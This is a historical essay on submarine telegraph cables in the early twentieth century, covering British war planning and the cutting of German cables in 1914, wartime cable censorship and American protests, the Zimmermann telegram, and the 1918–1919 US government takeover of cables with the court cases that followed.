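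French and German advocates of national cables used the episode to argue that their countries could not depend on British companies. Germany was already preparing its first Atlantic cable when the war began, so the war cannot explain all the growth in its network after 1900, but it made spending on cables much easier to justify to a parliament.

### Two cables across the Pacific

Like other countries, Britain's own colonies wanted to stop depending on a British cable company. Eastern Extension controlled the route between Britain and Australasia. Its prices were high, and several Australian colonies already paid it a subsidy. From about 1880 the Canadian railway engineer Sandford Fleming campaigned for a second route, from Vancouver to Australia and New Zealand, that would avoid the Mediterranean and land only on British soil.

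Governments usually preferred private companies for such work. Müller's *Beyond the Means of 99 Percent of the Population* explains that states disliked letting a foreign government land cables on their territory and worried about who would own them in a war. Private companies seemed neutral go-betweens. This did not apply to the Pacific route, because every landing would be within the empire.

A subsidy was still possible, and in 1899 Britain at first offered to cover part of any annual loss instead of sharing ownership. The colonies objected. There was too little traffic to attract private investors without a large promise of public money, which would have repeated the Red Sea bargain. A subsidised company would also have had to compete with Eastern Extension, which could ruin it by cutting prices, or buy it. President Ulysses Grant had told Congress in 1875 that something similar happened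 in the Atlantic, where a French cable of 1869 soon passed under the control of the companies he had hoped it would compete with.

Britain gave way later in 1899. It and Canada each took five eighteenths of the project, and New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland and New Zealand took two eighteenths each. The governments appointed the Pacific Cable Board, which opened the line in 1902 at a cost of about £2 million. Owning the line gave them a second route to Australia and a say in the price of telegrams sent there, though in Müller's account it did not make telegrams cheap for ordinary people.

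The United States took the other course. It had acquired the Philippines in 1898 and wanted a cable to Manila free of foreign control. Congress considered a government line, but John Mackay, head of the Commercial Cable Company, offered to build one without a subsidy. His Commercial Pacific Cable Company connected San Francisco to Manila in 1903 by way of Hawaii, Midway and Guam.

The company was American in name, but Eastern Extension secretly held half of its shares. Eastern's ally, the Danish Great Northern company, held a quarter, and Mackay's company held the rest. The American public learned of this only in the early 1920s. Spain had granted Eastern Extension a partial monopoly in the Philippines, which probably helps to explain why Mackay took it as a partner instead of fighting it. The cable was supposed to free Washington from British companies, but for nearly two decades it belonged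 mostly to one of them and its ally. A landing licence that required American owners would have done little without a way to check who the owners were.

### British war planning, 1911 and 1912

With the Pacific line open, messages could travel round the world on what the British called the All-Red Line, after the colour of the empire on maps. Bruton's *British cable telegraphy in World War One* describes it as a mixture of public and private cables. In 1911 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military strategy, estimated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa.

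The committee concluded that isolating Britain was practically impossible. An enemy would have to cut all 49 cables faster than repair ships could mend them, and Britain had the larger navy and most of the ships and equipment for cutting and repairing cables. Much of this safety was a by-product of commerce, since companies had laid most of the ocean cables to carry paying traffic. South Africa, with less traffic, had far less protection. An enemy could also do serious harm without isolating Britain, by cutting the one direct line to a threatened colony and forcing its messages onto a slow and crowded detour.

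Germany was easier to isolate because it had fewer cables, and several of the most important ran from Emden, on the North Sea, down the English Channel. According to Boyd's *The security of subsea cables*, the committee approved a plan in 1912 for the Post Office to cut all of Germany's main international cables under the Admiralty's direction. The Post Office had operated the short cables to the Continent since 1890, so the government could use its own civilian cable crews instead of requisitioning a company's ship.

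Many of the German cables ended in neutral countries such as Spain and Portugal. The Law Officers had advised in August 1900 that a warring state could cut a cable between an enemy station and a neutral one in enemy waters or on the high seas, but not in neutral waters. Greely's rule of 1898 was narrower and would have required the cutting ships to work close to the German coast. The Law Officers also thought a navy should not ordinarily cut a cable between two neutral places, but they declined to make that an absolute rule. The Post Office's cable ship *Alert* carried out the plan in August 1914.

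## 1914 to 1918: Britain cuts German cables and censors its own companies

### Cutting the German cables

*Alert* left Dover a few hours after Britain went to war at 11 p.m. on 4 August 1914. It had no escort because the navy could not spare a warship. Superintendent Bourdeaux, who directed the operation, was the only man on board who knew its purpose. Five German cables ran down the Channel to France, Spain and the Azores, with connections to Africa and the Americas. The crew hauled up each cable as they would for a repair, then cut it. They began with the line to Spain and cut three more during the night. The fifth took longer because the weather was getting worse and they had lost many of their grapnels. Just as they cut it, a group of French destroyers approached, and their crews cheered when they learned what *Alert* had been doing.

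Historians have established from the archives that *Alert* made the first cuts, and Ashdown (2021), in *CS Alert*, also names that ship. Many older accounts name *Telconia*. Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Zimmermann Telegram* does so, relying on a retired naval officer who spoke to her decades later. An account from the U.S. Department of Defense has *Telconia* cutting the Channel cables off Emden, which is on the North Sea. *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, written within a few years of the war, credits a British cruiser. Because *Alert* was a Post Office ship, civil servants made the first cuts, rather than the private cable-making company that owned *Telconia*.

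Boyd lists later cuts to the cables between Germany and Britain, between Liberia and Brazil, and between the Azores and New York. According to the Naval Submarine League's *German Special Submarine Operations During WW I*, a British warship shelled the German cable station on the Pacific island of Yap on 12 August, but a British cable ship cut the line to Brazil only in September 1915. Before the war, the Eastern Telegraph Company's group had agreed to keep spare cable and repair ships at suitable places around the empire.

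Britain and France also reused the German cables they had cut. Between July 1915 and February 1916, *Dacia*, a private company's ship, lifted nearly 450 nautical miles of German cable and relaid it between Brest, in France, and Casablanca, in Morocco. The ship then recovered another 800 miles to extend the link to Dakar. In 1917 the Post Office ran one of the two German Atlantic cables into Halifax, Nova Scotia, and France took the other into Brest. *Submarine Cable Telegraphy* puts the total captured at 20,000 nautical miles, most of Germany's pre-war network. The final ownership of these cables was left to the peace settlement.

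Germany also attacked cable stations, and the companies' employees were left to respond largely alone. According to Oxford's Museum of the History of Science, the station in the Cocos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, asked for military protection and got none. When a party from the German cruiser *Emden* landed there, the Eastern group's staff sent an alarm that led to the ship's destruction. They had also laid out spare cable as a decoy, and the Germans cut it along with the real cables.

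### Censors in the cable offices

On 4 August, before Britain had declared war, a New Zealand newspaper carried a notice from the Pacific Cable Board that "a strict censorship" had begun in London. Only the British government could send messages to Britain in code or cipher, according to Papers Past's *Censorship of Cable Messages*. A report from Sydney the next day said that every telegram had to be in plain English or French and carry the sender's full signature. Censors were also working in Bermuda and Jamaica, according to Papers Past.

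The War Office and the Admiralty, the departments for the army and the navy, gave the orders. Postmaster-General Charles Hobhouse, the minister usually responsible for telegraphs, told MPs on 10 August that he had no control over the censors, although the Post Office employed the cable officers. He offered to help a message along once the censor had passed it (Hansard, 1914).

Standing instructions in HKinTexts, a collection of Hong Kong records, show how officials expected censorship to work. The censor was to live at the telegraph companies' joint offices and set up his own office there. He had to assign his staff their duties and quarters and explain the Official Secrets Act to them. He also had to follow a set of orders for telegraph censors and forward suspicious telegrams to an officer of the General Staff. The company's clerks still took in the messages and worked the instruments,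 so the censor didn't need to know how to run a cable.

The censorship was slow at first. On 8 August the MP T. P. O'Connor asked for enough censors in the companies' offices to prevent delays, as Hansard records. Two days later he said that American newspapers' messages were read nine times: three in London, three at the cable station at Waterville in Ireland, and three across the Atlantic. Hobhouse promised to inquire but did not confirm the figure. By December, according to Spring Rice (1914), in *The British Ambassador (Spring Rice) to the Secretary of State*, the censors were handling about 50,000 commercial telegrams a day and delaying or stopping only a small number.

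Banning codes was harder on trade, as it had been during the South African War. Hobhouse told the Commons on 9 September that a commercial code might conceal a message "that does not appear on the face of the words used". One MP, Needham, suggested letting firms use codes, with prison or even death as the penalty for treason. Hobhouse replied that by the time anyone was punished, the message would already have done harm. According to Hansard, he had put Needham's view to the War Office and the Admiralty without persuading either.

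By December the government had a workable compromise. The American ambassador in London, Walter Hines Page, set out the new rules in full in a telegram to Washington, *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State* (Page, 1914). Merchants could use any of seven published codebooks for most countries outside Europe, though not for Argentina, Brazil or the Dutch East Indies. They had to name the code on the form and pay sixpence for each outgoing message. The Post Office arranged for messages to be decoded so that the censors could read them. Messages in private codes were stopped before they reached the censors. Firms could therefore keep most of the savings from using codes, but they lost secrecy because the state could read any message in a published code.

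### What the companies earned

The ban on codes increased the companies' revenue, because customers paid by the word. *Submarine Cable Telegraphy* gives the example of a firm that had sent about 40 coded cablegrams a week for £1 each. In plain English the same messages would have cost about £320. The companies also dropped most of their half-price service for messages that could wait, just as unreliable mail was leading people to send cables instead of letters. Government messages and press reports added more traffic.

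Before the war the Eastern Telegraph Company took in £1,409,477 a year, including investment income, according to Hansard (1913). During the war its annual receipts were about £2 million higher, which suggests a total of roughly £3.4 million. Sir J. D. Rees, a defender of the companies, told the Commons in September 1914 that the company's expenses had trebled, but Hansard records no figures from him in that exchange. Costs did not use up the extra income over the whole war, since *Submarine Cable Telegraphy* reports that the companies added considerably to their reserves. The article's best defence of them is that they faced unusually heavy repairs afterwards. One American group, which ran cables to Central and South America, cut its prices substantially even though it had a monopoly on most of its route.

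Customers got a poorer service for their money. Messages on the main routes took several days to arrive, and sometimes weeks.

### The call for a government takeover

On 10 September an MP named Cowan asked the prime minister whether the government would take "entire control of all British cables during the continuance of the War". He complained that the companies were making much larger profits from the code ban and showed no sign of lowering their rates.

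Hobhouse answered for the prime minister but did not address the question of control. He said the government was considering proposals from important cable companies to cut rates while the ban lasted. When Cowan asked whether the companies could refuse telegrams with abbreviated addresses, Hobhouse explained that the War Office and the Admiralty regulated transmission and that he was "merely a transmitting agent". Another MP, T. M. Healy, asked whether it was fair for companies to use military necessity to double their rates. According to Hansard, Hobhouse replied that he could not make himself responsible for "the morality of commercial companies".

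The government already had most of the military benefits of a takeover. Officials decided which messages went through, in what language and with what delay, and could read everything in plain text. *Submarine Cable Telegraphy* describes "voluminous" government traffic on the wartime cables.

Taking possession of the cables could also have been expensive for the government. Under an emergency clause like Western Union's, which the Public Record Office paper reprints, a company whose receipts had more than doubled could have claimed a very large sum for lost profit, whereas a company that kept operating under a censor had little lost profit to claim.

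The state would have needed the companies' people in any case. In 1915 the Post Office had to borrow staff from the Eastern Telegraph Company to operate the new cable to Russia. Eastern was already helping with more than transmission. Cable & Wireless' *WWI*, a page from Eastern's successor, describes Eastern and the radio firm Marconi helping the War Office and the Admiralty with censorship, listening in and confusing the enemy.

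Britain may also have held back for diplomatic reasons. American companies ran most of the Atlantic cables, and taking over their British offices would have meant seizing a neutral country's businesses. Ministers did not mention this in the Commons.

Censorship could not lower the companies' prices. When an MP asked about their charges on 9 September, Hobhouse said that "nothing but legislation can remedy that". He did not mention the emergency clauses, under which the government could have taken possession of the companies' British offices without a new Act. According to Hansard, he told the Commons on 17 September that he hoped to reach an agreement with the companies that day to cut rates outside Europe substantially. Since the companies had offered lower rates only while the ban lasted, the December codebook rules probably ended any reduction for most routes. That would explain why *Submarine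 Cable Telegraphy* reports that nearly all the large companies charged their normal rates throughout the war.

In 1917 a royal commission on trade within the empire predicted that nationalising the private cable companies would soon become one of "the most urgent problems for statesmanship", mainly because sending a cable cost too much for ordinary people. The government did use its power over the companies' ships, and at one point the Post Office had practically every available cable ship in its service.

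### American protests

The United States was neutral until April 1917, and it became more dependent on British cables after Britain cut the German ones. In 1913 the two direct cables to Germany had carried 826,000 messages. According to a review of Jonathan Winkler's book *Nexus* in Roads to the Great War (2026), many American officials at first sympathised with Britain, and the U.S. Navy closed German wireless stations in the United States. But the officials objected when British censors stopped American business messages.

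Western Union complained first. It wanted looser rules on addresses and the right to ask what had happened to stopped messages. Page forwarded a reply of 23 August from the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. Grey said that censors needed to see at a glance who had sent a message and who would receive it, although they made allowances for well-known firms. He refused to allow inquiries about stopped messages, saying that such inquiries would make the censorship less useful.

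On 26 September the U.S. State Department told Ambassador Page that it had received "a great many protests" from American firms and trade boards. It asked Britain to stop suppressing harmless commercial messages to neutral countries and to tell senders when a message did not get through (U.S. State Department, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*, 1914). Grey took the matter up with the chief censor, but the complaints continued. On 3 December Secretary of State Bryan passed on a protest from the cotton exchange at Galveston, Texas, whose members said that British censors were holding up their trade with neutral countries (Bryan, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*, 1914).

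Later that month Page asked the censor directly why he could not notify senders. The censor answered that a suspect who knew his message had been stopped would realise he was being watched. He also said it would be illegal to show Page the stopped telegrams. Page and the Swiss minister then made a joint complaint. On 21 December the British ambassador in Washington offered a partial concession. If the Americans gave a telegram's date and addresses, the censor would tell Page whether he had stopped it and why.

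The British reasons for stopping messages changed over the winter. Spring Rice had said the stopped messages might carry military and political news in concealed codes. In January 1915 Page reported that the censors were also trying to stop telegrams that promoted trade with the enemy. British officials had told him that, since Britain owned or controlled the cables to Denmark, it could stop every telegram or cut the lines, as the Americans had done in their war with Spain. Page accepted their assurance that they did not want to hinder genuine neutral trade, but he expected little change because they regarded the cables as a weapon.

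A British memorandum of 25 March spelled out the new policy. Censors would stop any message that clearly concerned a transaction with someone in an enemy country, even if the goods were not contraband and the sender was neutral. In the text that Page sent home, the government said that it applied the rule equally to British, Allied and neutral traders, and justified it as a refusal to let British cables be used for enemy trade. American exporters, however, often had no practical alternative to a British cable.

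Western Union had no more influence than its customers. It asked the State Department to seek permission for coded messages to neutral countries in Europe, but Grey replied in March that the government must settle such a question "without reference to the views" of a private cable company, according to the note that Page enclosed.

That spring Page gave up presenting individual cases. In a letter to Washington, he described the censors as courteous and "very firm" about their right to stop any message. By the time a complaint reached London, the business that the telegram concerned had usually been lost.

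In June Britain agreed to notify senders of stopped telegrams and to refund some or all of the charges. The terms were narrow:

- The sender had to apply through the government of the country where the message started, with a written statement from the addressee that it had not arrived.
- Britain would not refund less than five francs, explain how it had calculated a refund or consider any telegram sent before 15 June.
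- The sender's country had to treat British telegrams the same way, and the message had to comply with rules that Britain had announced on 3 August 1914.

According to the note in Page, Britain admitted no liability and said that international agreements gave it the right to censor. It was probably relying on the St Petersburg telegraph convention, which it had also been able to cite during the South African War.

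Robert Lansing, the new secretary of state, kept pressing Britain. In an autumn message, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*, he enclosed copies of two French notes that gave reasons for stopping particular telegrams, and he asked why British censors could not give reasons too. He later reminded Page that Britain had promised in 1914 to interfere as little as possible with genuine business telegrams between neutral countries. The State Department had repeated that promise to American firms, and he warned that Britain would now look dishonest if it refused even to investigate.

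Britain retreated where it could not control every route. In 1915 it stopped censoring its lines between North and South America because customers could use other cables and partial control only irritated people. Page reported this explanation in April 1917. Britain's position was much stronger on the Danish and Atlantic routes, where it gave up little beyond the refunds.

### The Zimmermann telegram

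British officials knowingly let through the most valuable message to cross Britain's cables during the war. Governments and their diplomats could still use code when private customers could not. In January 1917 Germany was about to resume unrestricted submarine warfare and expected that this might bring the United States into the war. Its foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, drafted the message, a secret proposal that Mexico ally with Germany if that happened and regain American territory in return.

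Germany no longer had its own transatlantic cable, and its enemies could intercept its radio messages. The US government had let German diplomats use the American telegraph link, believing this would help peace efforts. According to EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, the Zimmermann telegram left Berlin for Copenhagen on 16 January and crossed by cable from Søndervig, in Denmark, to Newcastle. It then went through London and across the Atlantic, reaching the German embassy in Washington on 19 January. The embassy forwarded it to Mexico City in a simpler code, but by then Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking unit, had uncovered its contents.

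Boyd explains that German messages had to use neutral cables that crossed British-controlled territory, where the government could demand copies of all the traffic. Britain therefore did not have to tap a cable at sea, which few people then thought was possible. In early 1918 the U.S. Army asked the telephone company AT&T to test the idea. According to the Naval Submarine League, AT&T's engineers lifted a working cable, put a sleeve around it and read the signals without the operators ashore noticing.

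Britain thus benefited from cutting some cables and leaving others open. *Alert* had removed Germany's independent routes, and the Danish cable that Britain had said in 1915 it could cut carried Zimmermann's message two years later. Boyd says that Germany, too, avoided cutting the Atlantic cables for most of the war, because it thought doing so would damage its own communications as much as the Allies'.

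Britain passed the telegram to President Woodrow Wilson's government, and American newspapers published a translation. The British said they had obtained it in Mexico, which hid that they were reading traffic on the American diplomatic link. Wilson cited the telegram when he asked Congress for war on 2 April 1917. German submarine attacks on ships were also a cause of American entry.

The United States changed its view of censorship once it was at war. The U.S. Navy began censoring every message sent to, from or through the United States on the Atlantic cables at midnight on 25 July 1917. Three weeks later Lansing, who had spent much of 1915 asking Britain to be less strict, telegraphed Page that it would not be wise for the British to relax their censorship "in any way".

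## 1918 to 1919: the United States takes possession of its private cables

The U.S. Navy had censored the Atlantic cables since July 1917, so by late 1918 the American government could already stop any message it disliked. Britain had settled for censorship and left its cable companies to run their own offices. The United States went further in November 1918, five days after the fighting in Europe stopped, by taking legal possession of every ocean cable that American companies operated.

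### Burleson's campaign for the wires

The takeover began on land, with the telegraph and telephone systems. Albert Burleson, who became postmaster general in 1913, wanted the government to own them as well as run the mails. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) traces this idea through a long line of postmasters general, starting in 1845, and notes that by 1913 no other major country left its telephones in private hands. Burleson argued for public ownership in his first annual report and sent the Senate a study of nearly 150 pages in January 1914. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran the largest telephone network, campaigned against him. President Woodrow Wilson, who had written that regulating a monopoly was usually better than owning it, gave Burleson little help.

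In January 1918 James Aswell, a congressman from Louisiana, proposed that the government run the telephones permanently. His bill died in committee. On 27 June he tried again with a resolution for government control that would last only as long as the war. The House committee heard three witnesses, Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy, all already in favour of public ownership. They said that military secrets might reach the enemy over private lines and that a strike could cripple communications.

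A strike was a real danger for a few days. The telegraphers' union had called one at Western Union for 8 July and backed down only when the secretary of labor asked it to. Newcomb Carlton, Western Union's president, told a Senate committee that he saw no need for a takeover, though he had said in public that he would prefer a takeover to giving in to the union.

Many members of Congress distrusted Burleson. Martin Madden, a Republican from Illinois, called him a "bug" on government ownership, but conceded that the House would give Wilson any power he asked for to win the war. The resolution's supporters then produced a letter from Wilson, and the House passed it by 222 votes to 4. To win votes, they had stressed that control would be temporary, and Wilson had promised to use the power only if the telegraphers struck. He signed the resolution on 16 July and used it six days later, although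 the union had called off its strike.

### What Congress gave the president

During the war, Congress allowed the president to supervise or take possession of any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system "whenever he shall deem it necessary for the national security or defense", and then to operate it in whatever way was "needful or desirable". Congress did not define necessity or require him to give reasons. The full text of this authorization is in *A Proclamation* (1918), which President Wilson issued on 22 July to take over the land lines.

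The president would decide what compensation was just for the cable owners. An owner who disagreed would receive 75 per cent of that sum at once and could sue the United States for more.

Congress also barred control from continuing after the president proclaimed that the parties had exchanged ratifications of the peace treaty. But the Senate never approved the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not formally end its war with Germany until 1921. If Congress had not ended control sooner, the resolution would have let the government keep the wires for about three years.

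### Running the land lines through their owners

Burleson took control of the land lines at midnight on 31 July. The Post Office had nobody who could run a national telephone system, so Wilson's proclamation left the companies' managers in place, working in their companies' names. It also allowed the companies to keep paying regular dividends. Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, went to his first meeting with Burleson afraid that he would lose his company. Burleson had expected an autocrat but soon treated Vail as a confidential adviser.

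The contract that followed was generous to AT&T. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Control of Telephone Communications* (1937), AT&T proposed the terms and Burleson accepted them. The government would pay the system's expenses, taxes and interest, set aside money for wear and tear, and maintain AT&T's dividend at eight dollars a share. Like the guarantee to the Red Sea cable company sixty years earlier, the contract gave investors a fixed return and left the state with the risk of loss. In December Burleson put a board of four company executives, two of them from AT&T, in charge of daily operations.

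Burleson used his new authority mainly to merge competitors. In 1913 AT&T had promised the Justice Department that it would stop buying rival telephone companies. Burleson now ordered telephone companies to go ahead with consolidation and approved 34 mergers of competing systems. He believed that a single network would be cheaper and reach more people. He had made the same argument for public ownership before the war, and he would soon apply it to the cables.

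### When the government took the cables

Wilson's cable proclamation is dated 2 November 1918, nine days before the armistice. As quoted by Chief Justice Edward White (1919) in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson*, it covered every cable system "owned or controlled and operated" by companies formed under American law. This test depended on who ran a cable, so on paper it included the Atlantic cables that Western Union leased from British owners and the Commercial Pacific line to Manila, despite that company's hidden foreign owners.

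Accounts of when Burleson took possession differ by two days. Judge Learned Hand (1919), in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Same*, dated the seizure to 16 November, but Burleson's own order, No. 2351, is dated 18 November. The newspaper report *Control Appeal Heard* says that Solicitor General King, arguing for the government in the Supreme Court, stated that the cables passed to Burleson fourteen days after Wilson signed the proclamation. This suggests that legal possession began on Saturday, 16 November, and that Burleson issued his order the following Monday.

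The companies' lawyer, Charles Evans Hughes, made a more serious accusation. He told the Supreme Court that Wilson had signed the proclamation only after the armistice, despite its earlier date. King denied this, but both lawyers agreed that Burleson had received the cables after the fighting stopped. White gave the printed date and did not address the dispute.

Burleson's order followed the pattern of the land-line order. Officers and operators would carry on as before, and he would "coordinate and unify" the services into a national system. Possession let the government decide who managed the cables and whether they competed. It did not change what could pass over them, because the Navy kept its separate power to censor messages.

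Burleson had a practical reason to want this. Each of the large telegraph companies had its own cables, and on 19 November he said that a recent breakdown on one cable system had shown the need to switch traffic freely between systems. His point was reasonable, but it applied equally in peacetime.

Ten days later Burleson drafted a statement for Wilson that had little to do with war. In *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, Burleson (1918) urged Congress to continue federal control of the telegraphs and telephones and to arrange to buy them. He estimated their physical value at no more than about $1.8 billion, two thirds of which belonged to AT&T's Bell system. Because the government could borrow more cheaply than the companies, he thought the savings would pay for the purchase in about 25 years. He argued that other governments already owned their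 wires, that competitors were running duplicate lines of poles along the same roads, and that a unified network could reach every house. He did not ask to buy the cables as such. But the draft makes it hard to believe that military need was his main motive for controlling the land lines, and it gave some support to Hughes's charge that he had the same plan for the cables.

### Western Union and Commercial Cable under one manager

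Western Union and the Commercial Cable Company competed for American traffic across the Atlantic. On 4 December, Burleson wrote to Commercial's president, Clarence Mackay, that one person would now manage both systems so that the public and the press could use the full capacity of all the cables. The newspaper report *Filed Against Sec. Burleson* reprints the letter. Burleson chose George Ward, Commercial's vice-president, for the job. At this point, Western Union faced having a competitor run its cables.

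Commercial sued the same day. Its counsel were William Cook and Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice who had narrowly lost the presidential election of 1916 to Wilson. The Morning Oregonian's *Merger of Wire Cables Authorized* (1918) summarises their complaint:

- Wilson himself had told Congress on 11 November that the war "thus comes to an end", so after that date the government could only wind up what it already controlled.
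- Burleson said he needed the cables for the peace negotiations, but he had also taken the lines to Cuba, South America and the Pacific.
- The Atlantic cables were already working at full capacity and giving the government priority, so possession could not make the service faster or better.
- The compensation would be unfair, because Burleson had an interest in paying as little as possible.
- Merging the companies' staff, customers and equipment would destroy Commercial as a separate business and push it into accepting public ownership or a permanent merger.

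The claim about capacity was a direct answer to Burleson. Combining the two systems would help if one had room while the other had a queue, but if every cable was full, a single manager could add little except when one broke. The courts never heard evidence on whether the cables were full. The claim about priority may have been true of Commercial, but Western Union had been less accommodating. A dispatch in U.S. Navy records describes an October 1918 plan to send up to 5,000 words of press reports a day under a "Government" label. Western Union said it could not carry out the plan without changes, and its local officials said they feared trouble with the British government. The dispatch's writer thought that excuse absurd and suspected that the company disliked the low rates.

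On 10 December, officials of one cable company said the British government had asked them not to make Burleson's changes until its officials had approved them, according to *Cable Control* (1918), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Dominion*. Burleson could appoint whoever he liked in New York, but American orders had no force in Britain or Canada, where many of the cables came ashore. Half of each Atlantic cable system therefore still depended on another government's permission.

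Ward refused the post, and on 12 December Burleson gave it to Carlton. Burleson wrote in his order that the combined system needed "persons in complete accord with the ends desired". He barred Mackay, Ward and Cook from any part in running the cables.

*Carlton Heads Cable Systems* reports what both sides told the press. Carlton said he would have preferred Ward to accept, and that he disliked taking over the details of a system "which may again become competitive". He also opposed government ownership, though he thought consolidating the cables would help American exporters. Ward called it unjust to put a competitor in charge of his company's property. Commercial then gave way under protest, and at Carlton's request it appointed one of its own vice-presidents, George Clapperton, to supervise its stations.

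Commercial's own staff therefore kept doing the day-to-day work. Ward still had good reason to worry, because Western Union would keep anything it had learned about a competitor's customers and costs after the government returned the cables and offices.

On 19 March 1919 Burleson went further and put A. F. Adams, a member of his operating board, in charge of Mackay's business in place of its officers and directors. Janson and Yoo describe this as a purge of Commercial Cable. But the order's title refers to the Postal Telegraph system, the Mackay group's land-line company, so the order probably affected mainly the land lines.

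### Judge Hand's reasoning

Commercial Cable and Commercial Pacific sued separately, and Hand, a federal trial judge in New York, dismissed both suits. The government had objected that the companies were in effect suing the United States and the president, but Hand set those objections aside because he thought the main issue was important enough to decide.

The companies based their argument about necessity on a line of Supreme Court decisions about laws that take effect only when an official finds that some fact is true. In such cases, a court may ask whether a reasonable person could have made that finding. The companies argued that Congress had allowed the cables to be seized only if it was necessary, so a court could ask whether it was.

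Hand answered that those decisions concerned rules for private people's future conduct, whereas the joint resolution was "the sovereign act of condemning the temporary possession of private property for public ...". For such an act, a court needed to ask only whether the use was public.

If Congress had handed the cables to a private person, it would have had to name the public purpose and hold that person to it. But the president has constitutional duties that courts do not supervise, and carrying them out is itself a public use. Congress may vote money for the president to spend as commander in chief without asking what he will buy, and Hand thought it could put property at his disposal in the same way. Since Congress could have given him the cables at once, it could also let him choose when to take them.

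Hand found that Congress had meant to do just that. Under the words "whenever he shall deem it necessary", the president's "conclusion is the single condition". Congress wrote those words at the height of the war, when the president had to act quickly, and Hand thought it inconceivable that Congress wanted him to defend his reasons in a lawsuit. If the president had to do so whenever he used the means Congress gave him, Hand wrote, government would become "in the final analysis not one of laws, but of courts".

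The remaining question was whether cables were suited to any of the president's duties. During the fighting they plainly were, because armies in Europe and Asia depended on fast messages. Even if the companies were already giving the best possible service, the commander in chief could choose between using a private cable and taking it. He could also take cables that ran to places far from the war, because the enemy might have spies anywhere and supplies came from all over the world.

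Hand gave several reasons why the armistice did not change this. Congress had extended the power until the peace treaty took effect, so it clearly did not intend the power to end with the fighting. In law a war normally lasts until a treaty ends it, and an armistice only suspends the fighting. American troops were occupying part of Germany and were still in Russia. His most far-reaching reason was that the president also had to negotiate the peace. Hand held that a country fights for particular aims and that its security depends on whether the settlement achieves them. The president might need quick and secret communication with any part of the world that could affect the talks, so his role as negotiator, like his role as commander, could justify possession of the cables.

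Hand thought Burleson's alleged bias was irrelevant to compensation, because under the resolution the president would set the initial amount. A company that disagreed could go to the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the United States. The Supreme Court had approved a similar arrangement in 1912, when the government used patents belonging to the German arms maker Krupp. Hand thought payment could wait because nobody could say in advance when possession of the cables would begin, how long it would last or what damage it would do. He also thought the companies could not object that the merger might break the antitrust laws.

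Hand accepted that the companies' allegations would make a good case if courts could examine whether the seizure was necessary. A cable can only carry messages, and the companies claimed that they already carried them as well as anyone could. "The decision may be wrong," he wrote of the president's choice, and it might even have had a purpose that Congress did not intend, but he thought the remedy lay outside the courts.

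The opinion is most persuasive on the wording of the resolution. Congress could have required reasons but did not. The argument about peace negotiations is harder to limit, because almost any large business might help a government in negotiations. The resolution itself limited the power by listing four kinds of property, setting an end date and providing a right to sue for payment. Hand's deference depended on Congress having acted first. He distinguished older cases in which officers had seized property in an emergency without a statute, where he said courts did have to check that the emergency was real.

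### A ruling that lost its force

The Supreme Court heard the companies' appeals on 7 March 1919. King told the justices that the government needed the cables more than it had before the armistice, and pointed out that the State Department now had an entire wire to Europe for its own use. The Southland Times' *American Cables* (1919) carried a Washington report of 29 April that Burleson had ordered the cables returned to their private owners. The Treaty of Versailles was still two months from signature, so by Hand's reasoning and King's, the president still had a use for the cables when Burleson gave them up.

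The government then told the Court that it no longer had any interest in the case. The companies still wanted a decision because they feared that the government might seize the cables again and might one day claim the money the cables had earned. According to White, Burleson's officials had kept those revenues in separate accounts and returned them all, and the companies accepted that this was enough.

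On 9 June the Court held that the dispute was moot, meaning that nothing remained for a court to decide. White thought the companies' fears were too speculative to keep the case going, but he also thought it wrong to leave in place a judgment against them that they could no longer appeal. The Court therefore ordered Hand's court to set aside its decrees and dismiss the suits without prejudice, which left the companies free to sue again. Later judges could still draw on Hand's published opinion, but it did not bind them.

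A week earlier the Court had reached much the same conclusion about the telephones. South Dakota's courts had forbidden a local telephone company to charge the higher rates that Burleson had ordered. In *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. South Dakota* (1919), the justices upheld the rates by eight votes to one. They held that Congress could authorise the takeover under its war powers, and that courts could not judge whether conditions had justified it or whether the president's motives were proper. Congress had preserved the states' "lawful police regulations", but the Court ruled that this did not let states set local telephone rates while the federal government ran the system.

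So Hand's central point, that necessity was for the president to judge, became the Supreme Court's position just as his ruling lost its force. The cases differed, though, because Wilson had taken the telephones in July 1918, during the fighting. The Court never decided whether he could take private property for the first time after an armistice, but it wrote so broadly in the telephone case that a cable company that sued again would probably have lost.

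### Costs and results

The government held the cables for less than six months and the land lines for a year.

| | Land telegraphs and telephones | Ocean cables |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation | 22 July 1918 | Dated 2 November 1918 |
| Possession began | Midnight, 31 July 1918 | 16 November 1918 |
| Who ran them | The companies' own managers, later under a board of company executives | The companies' own managers, then Western Union's president over all of them |
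| Payment to owners | Contract with AT&T guaranteeing its expenses and dividends | The cables' own revenues, returned to the companies |
| Return | Midnight, 31 July 1919 | Ordered by 29 April 1919 |
| Supreme Court | Upheld the takeover | Dismissed the case as moot |

The Treasury's loss came from the land lines. Janson and Yoo put it at just over $13 million, of which AT&T received $9 million after giving up a further $4 million that the government owed it. The rest went to the independent telephone companies and the telegraph companies. The total loss was small compared with Burleson's $1.2 billion valuation of the Bell system.

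The takeover cost customers much more than it cost the Treasury. In August 1918 Burleson let telephone companies charge new subscribers between $5 and $15 for a connection, a fee AT&T had long wanted. He justified it as a way to save labour and materials during the war. A week after the armistice he cut it to $3.50 but made it permanent. He raised long-distance telephone charges by 20 per cent from January 1919 and local charges in March. Janson and Yoo put the combined telephone increases at roughly $50 million, nearly four times the Treasury's cost. Courts in ten states blocked about $16 million of the increases until the Supreme Court's decision in June.

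Burleson also failed to prevent strikes, the emergency on which Wilson had based his promise to Congress. In April 1919 a telephone strike spread across New England. Burleson said government employees had no right to strike and refused to raise wages under pressure. Telegraph operators went on strike in June.

### Why the wires went back

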